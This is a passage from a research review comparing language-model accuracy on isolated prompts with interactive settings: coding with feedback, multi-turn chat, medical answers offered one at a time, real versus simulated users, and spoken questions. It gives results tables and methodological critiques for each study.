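Programmers often start with a vague request and correct the result. Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Talk*, imitated this with ten models and three sets of programming problems. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, cut each problem down to one sentence. For example, the summary of a problem about how long an airline passenger waits for lunch left out details such as the order in which the two flight attendants serve the seats. The tested model wrote a program, a simulated user commented on it, and the model tried again, up to five times. At each attempt, the model received the summary, its last program and the last comment, but not the rest of the conversation.

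The table gives the average share of tests that the models' programs passed, in percent:

| Condition | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete problem, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| Summary, no user | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Corrected lines of code | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| A paragraph of comments | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| A one-sentence comment | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| A rewritten request | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |

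With the same models, the gap ranges from −9 points (corrected code on APPS) to 52 (a rewritten request on LiveCodeBench). The negative gaps are not surprising, because the simulated user has the complete problem and a correct solution, and the model gets five attempts instead of one. The 52-point gap is more surprising, because models that received rewritten requests did worse than models that had no user and only criticized their own programs. Pan and colleagues suggest that models recognize older problems from a rewording, while LiveCodeBench is too new for that. This could explain why rewritten requests helped less there, but not why models did worse with them than without a user.

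Pan and colleagues write that the rankings "often permute greatly". To measure this, they add up how many places each model moves and divide by the largest possible total, so 0 means the same order and 1 means a complete reversal. When the user corrected lines of code, the measure was between 0.22 and 0.35, an average move of one to two places among ten models. The strongest models generally stayed near the top and the weaker ones moved more. Some models moved four places on LiveCodeBench, but that set has only 70 problems, so close scores can change order by chance. Repeating the one-attempt test would show how far models move without any interaction.

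Uneven feedback probably doesn't explain the changes in the models' ranking. The simulated user correctly judged whether a program worked in 77% to 96% of its comments, depending on the problems and the kind of feedback, and this rate varied little between the tested models.

### General chat

Nearly all models can do worse in everyday conversation than on single requests without their ranking changing. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) took single requests from AlpacaEval, a widely used chat benchmark, and put related questions and answers before them, for up to eight user messages in total. Each request still makes sense without the earlier turns.

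A language model, GPT-4.1, then compared pairs of replies. In one test, it compared each model's reply in conversation with the same model's reply to the single request. A result below 50% means that the model usually did worse in conversation. In the other test, it compared each model's replies, in both settings, with GPT-4's replies to the single requests. These are the tested models' win rates, in percent:

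| Model | Conversation against own single reply | Single reply against GPT-4 | Conversation against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | 88.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.5 | 69.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 41.1 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | 60.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.2 | 49.7 | 48.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9 | 42.2 | 36.8 |
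| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5 | 27.7 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 | 16.3 | 18.7 |

Nine of the ten models did worse in conversation than in their own single replies. The ranking against GPT-4 changed only by two swaps between adjacent models with nearly equal scores, and GPT-5 Chat stayed first. In the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families, the larger model did worse against its own single replies than the smaller model did against its own, perhaps because the larger model's single replies were harder to beat.

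These figures measure which reply a judge preferred, and the reply that loses can still be correct. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer replies. Graf and colleagues correct for length in the comparison with GPT-4 but not when they compare a model with itself, so some of the losses in the self-comparison may come from shorter replies. The results are good evidence that conversation changes how models answer, but weak evidence that it harms their reasoning.

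### Medical answers offered one at a time

Medical exam questions usually list all the possible answers together, but Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) spread them over a conversation in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. The model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong answer and asks whether to stick or switch, and this continues until the options run out. A single switch counts as a failure, so a model with a 95% chance of being right at each of three steps has a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of finishing with the right answer.

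Seventeen models answered this way, without writing out any reasoning. They scored lower than when they saw all the options at once, by an average of 16.4 points on MedQA (questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam), 17.3 on MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and 13.5 on difficult cases published in the American Medical Association's journals.

Three models, Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, raise these average losses. They scored between 58% and 70% on MedQA when shown all the options together, but about 6% in conversation. On the other two sets, they scored about 13% in conversation. Tossing a coin at every step would give 12.5% after three steps and 6.3% after four. The similar scores across model sizes suggest that the models mishandled the stick-or-switch prompt, not that they lost their medical knowledge in conversation. Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA is 7.6 points.

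GPT-5.2 lost between 0.8 and 2.5 points, a net three to ten questions out of 400, and stayed first on all three sets. The rankings below it changed more. Llama 3.1 70B led Qwen2.5 72B by about one point on MedQA when all the options appeared together. In conversation, Llama lost 17 points and Qwen lost 2, which left Llama well behind. On the journal cases, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth.

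GPT-5.2 did less well when the user suggested one wrong answer after another and it had to keep choosing "None of the above". It did so to the end on 70% of the MedQA questions but only 49% of the journal cases. Guo and colleagues report that the 17 models lost an average of 32 points on this test on MedQA. However, their table lists identical single-message scores for this test and the ordinary one. The 32 points therefore appear to compare success at rejecting wrong answers with success at finding right ones, which are different tasks.

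Another test measured whether models can tell good suggestions from bad ones. After correctly rejecting one wrong answer on a journal case, GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 93% of the time when the user suggested it, and a different wrong answer 20% of the time. GPT-4o accepted the right answer 94% of the time and the wrong one 53% of the time. A test that offered only right answers would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

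### What real people add

Real patients don't recite a case and then offer a list of diagnoses. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and the answer key.

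When the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

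In the transcripts, the loss on conditions has two parts. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about 26 points less than on their own. At least 34 more points were lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. Only the first loss resembles the gaps in the other studies, because the second depends on what participants did with a correct suggestion. Even the first may not be entirely due to poor reasoning, because the researchers asked directly for conditions when testing the models alone, whereas a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor.

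People often didn't know which symptoms mattered. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which kept the model from considering anything else. Others had to pick from several suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Users sometimes steered a conversation away from the model's mistakes.

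Simulated patients reproduced little of this. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did. Its choices of what to do also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. Simulated patients and real people also did better at naming relevant conditions in different scenarios. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have overestimated the assistant and looked for its weaknesses in the wrong scenarios.

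Customer service shows a similar difference. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how an assistant built on GPT-5.2 handled the same 165 airline and shopping requests from 451 people and 31 simulated users. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. People sent more short messages (29%, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer) and fewer polite ones (15%, compared with 49%). They also gave less information at once and complained more when things went wrong.

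The success rates depend on an automatic check of the final database, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful. The participants were playing a role, so real customers might behave differently.

These results do not imply that all gaps measured with simulated users are too small. The simulated customers in this study made the task easier by volunteering too much information, whereas the simulated user in Laban and colleagues' sharding test makes it harder by revealing one fact at a time. Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer changed the success rate of the same GPT-4o assistant by nearly 9 points. Two studies can therefore report different gaps for the same model just because they used different simulators.

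### Spoken questions

Voice assistants show some of the largest reported gaps. VERA, a benchmark by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, consists of 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks, reworded so that a synthetic voice can read them aloud. Long documents remain in writing. The researchers report an average gap of 40.4 points between text and voice. These are some of the accuracies behind it, in percent:

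| System | Mathematics | Web research | Science | Long documents | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 74.8 | 12.3 | 42.2 | 80.8 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o, text | 10.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 12.2 | 37.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-realtime, voice | 6.1 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 27.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 with a spoken narrator | 59.1 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 27.0 |

The 40.4-point gap is between GPT-5, which could search the web, and GPT-realtime, which could not. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-realtime is only 5.2 points. Neither figure comes from a paired comparison, in which GPT-realtime would also get the same questions in writing. Lin and colleagues decided against that baseline because a voice model built for speed would still favour speed when reading text. Their choice suits a comparison of products, but it leaves open how much of the loss comes from speech and how much from a weaker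 or faster model. They say they cannot isolate the effect of speech.

The last row is closer to a controlled test. GPT-5 does the reasoning, and a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, turns it into speech. This spoken version is 15.7 points less accurate in mathematics than GPT-5 in text. But GPT-5 itself scored 63.5% on these 115 problems when the researchers told it to think harder, 11 points less than with little effort, so the text baseline is unstable too. On long documents, the spoken version scored almost zero because the questions require exact wording, which Llama changed.

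VERA tested voice systems from 2025 or earlier. The gap could be much smaller for later systems, or larger if text models improved faster than voice systems, so the 40.4-point figure may not apply to current voice assistants.

### Models released since summer 2026

None of the studies in the table below tests Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest models with paired results are GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled 0731, all in Intent-Eval. Liu, Tan and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna with differently organized tools, but only on tasks that require tools, so their study has no isolated score for it.

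Some other tests of recent models also lack an isolated version for comparison. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) had models play 474 games in which they must ask questions to uncover hidden information. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 74.2% of its games and GPT-5.4 won 49.2%. The main test doesn't pose the same games with all the information in one message, so neither score measures a gap between isolated and interactive reasoning. A reply in the wrong format also loses the game immediately, so the scores reflect format-following as well as reasoning.

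Results for one company's earlier models show no clear trend. On the medical journal cases, the loss shrank from 16.8 points for GPT-4o to 2.3 for GPT-5.2. But in Tack and colleagues' test of changing requests, GPT 5.5 lost slightly more on grade-school mathematics than GPT 5.1 did. Extrapolating from these results could predict either almost no gap or a large one for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it needs its own test.

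### The paired studies side by side

The gaps below are averages over models unless the table gives a range. An average of the whole column would have no clear meaning, because the studies use different scoring rules and those by Bean and colleagues and Lin and colleagues are only loosely paired.

| Study | Embedding | Tasks | Newest models tested | Gap | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kartáč and colleagues | Dialogue with a travel assistant | Times, prices, distances | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | 36 | No models with a thinking mode |
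| Laban and colleagues | Facts revealed over several turns | Six tasks, including code and mathematics | o3, GPT-4.1 | 27 | Unusually passive simulated user |
| Handa and Azad | Clues over several turns, with search | Questions that combine facts | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | Rewording also makes the search worse |
| Chen and colleagues | Facts over several turns, some with changes | Mathematics, code, databases, function calls | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 to 44, depending on the dialogue | Suspiciously similar database scores |
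| Tack and colleagues | Requests that change | Grade-school mathematics | GPT-5.5 | 16 to 22 | Some requests may be ambiguous |
| Lee and colleagues | Format request, without blocking | Mathematics, science, logic puzzles | GPT-5.4 nano | −2.5 to 6.6 | One answer per question |
| Paturi and colleagues | A tool that can't answer the question | Mostly easy facts | Grok 4.1 Fast | 35 | Little reasoning over several steps |
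| Zhang and colleagues | Calculator calls | Grade-school mathematics | Qwen3 32B, GPT-4.1-mini | 14 to 33 | Only three models, none recent |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | Ability to run code | Competition mathematics | GPT-5 | −5.5 | Problems chosen to suit code |
| Pan and colleagues | Vague request, then feedback | Code | DeepSeek V3 | −9 to 52, depending on the feedback | The user has the solution |
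| Graf and colleagues | Earlier turns on related topics | General chat | GPT-5.2 | Nine of ten models worse; no gap in accuracy | Measures a judge's preference |
| Guo and colleagues | Answers offered one at a time | Medical questions | GPT-5.2 | 14 to 17; 1 to 3 for GPT-5.2 | Three models may have misread the prompt |
| Bean and colleagues | Conversation with a member of the public | Medical scenarios | GPT-4o | 26 in the model's suggestions; at least 60 in the person's answer | Models from 2024 |
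| Lin and colleagues | Speech | Mathematics, science, facts, research, documents | GPT-realtime | 40 | Compares two different models |
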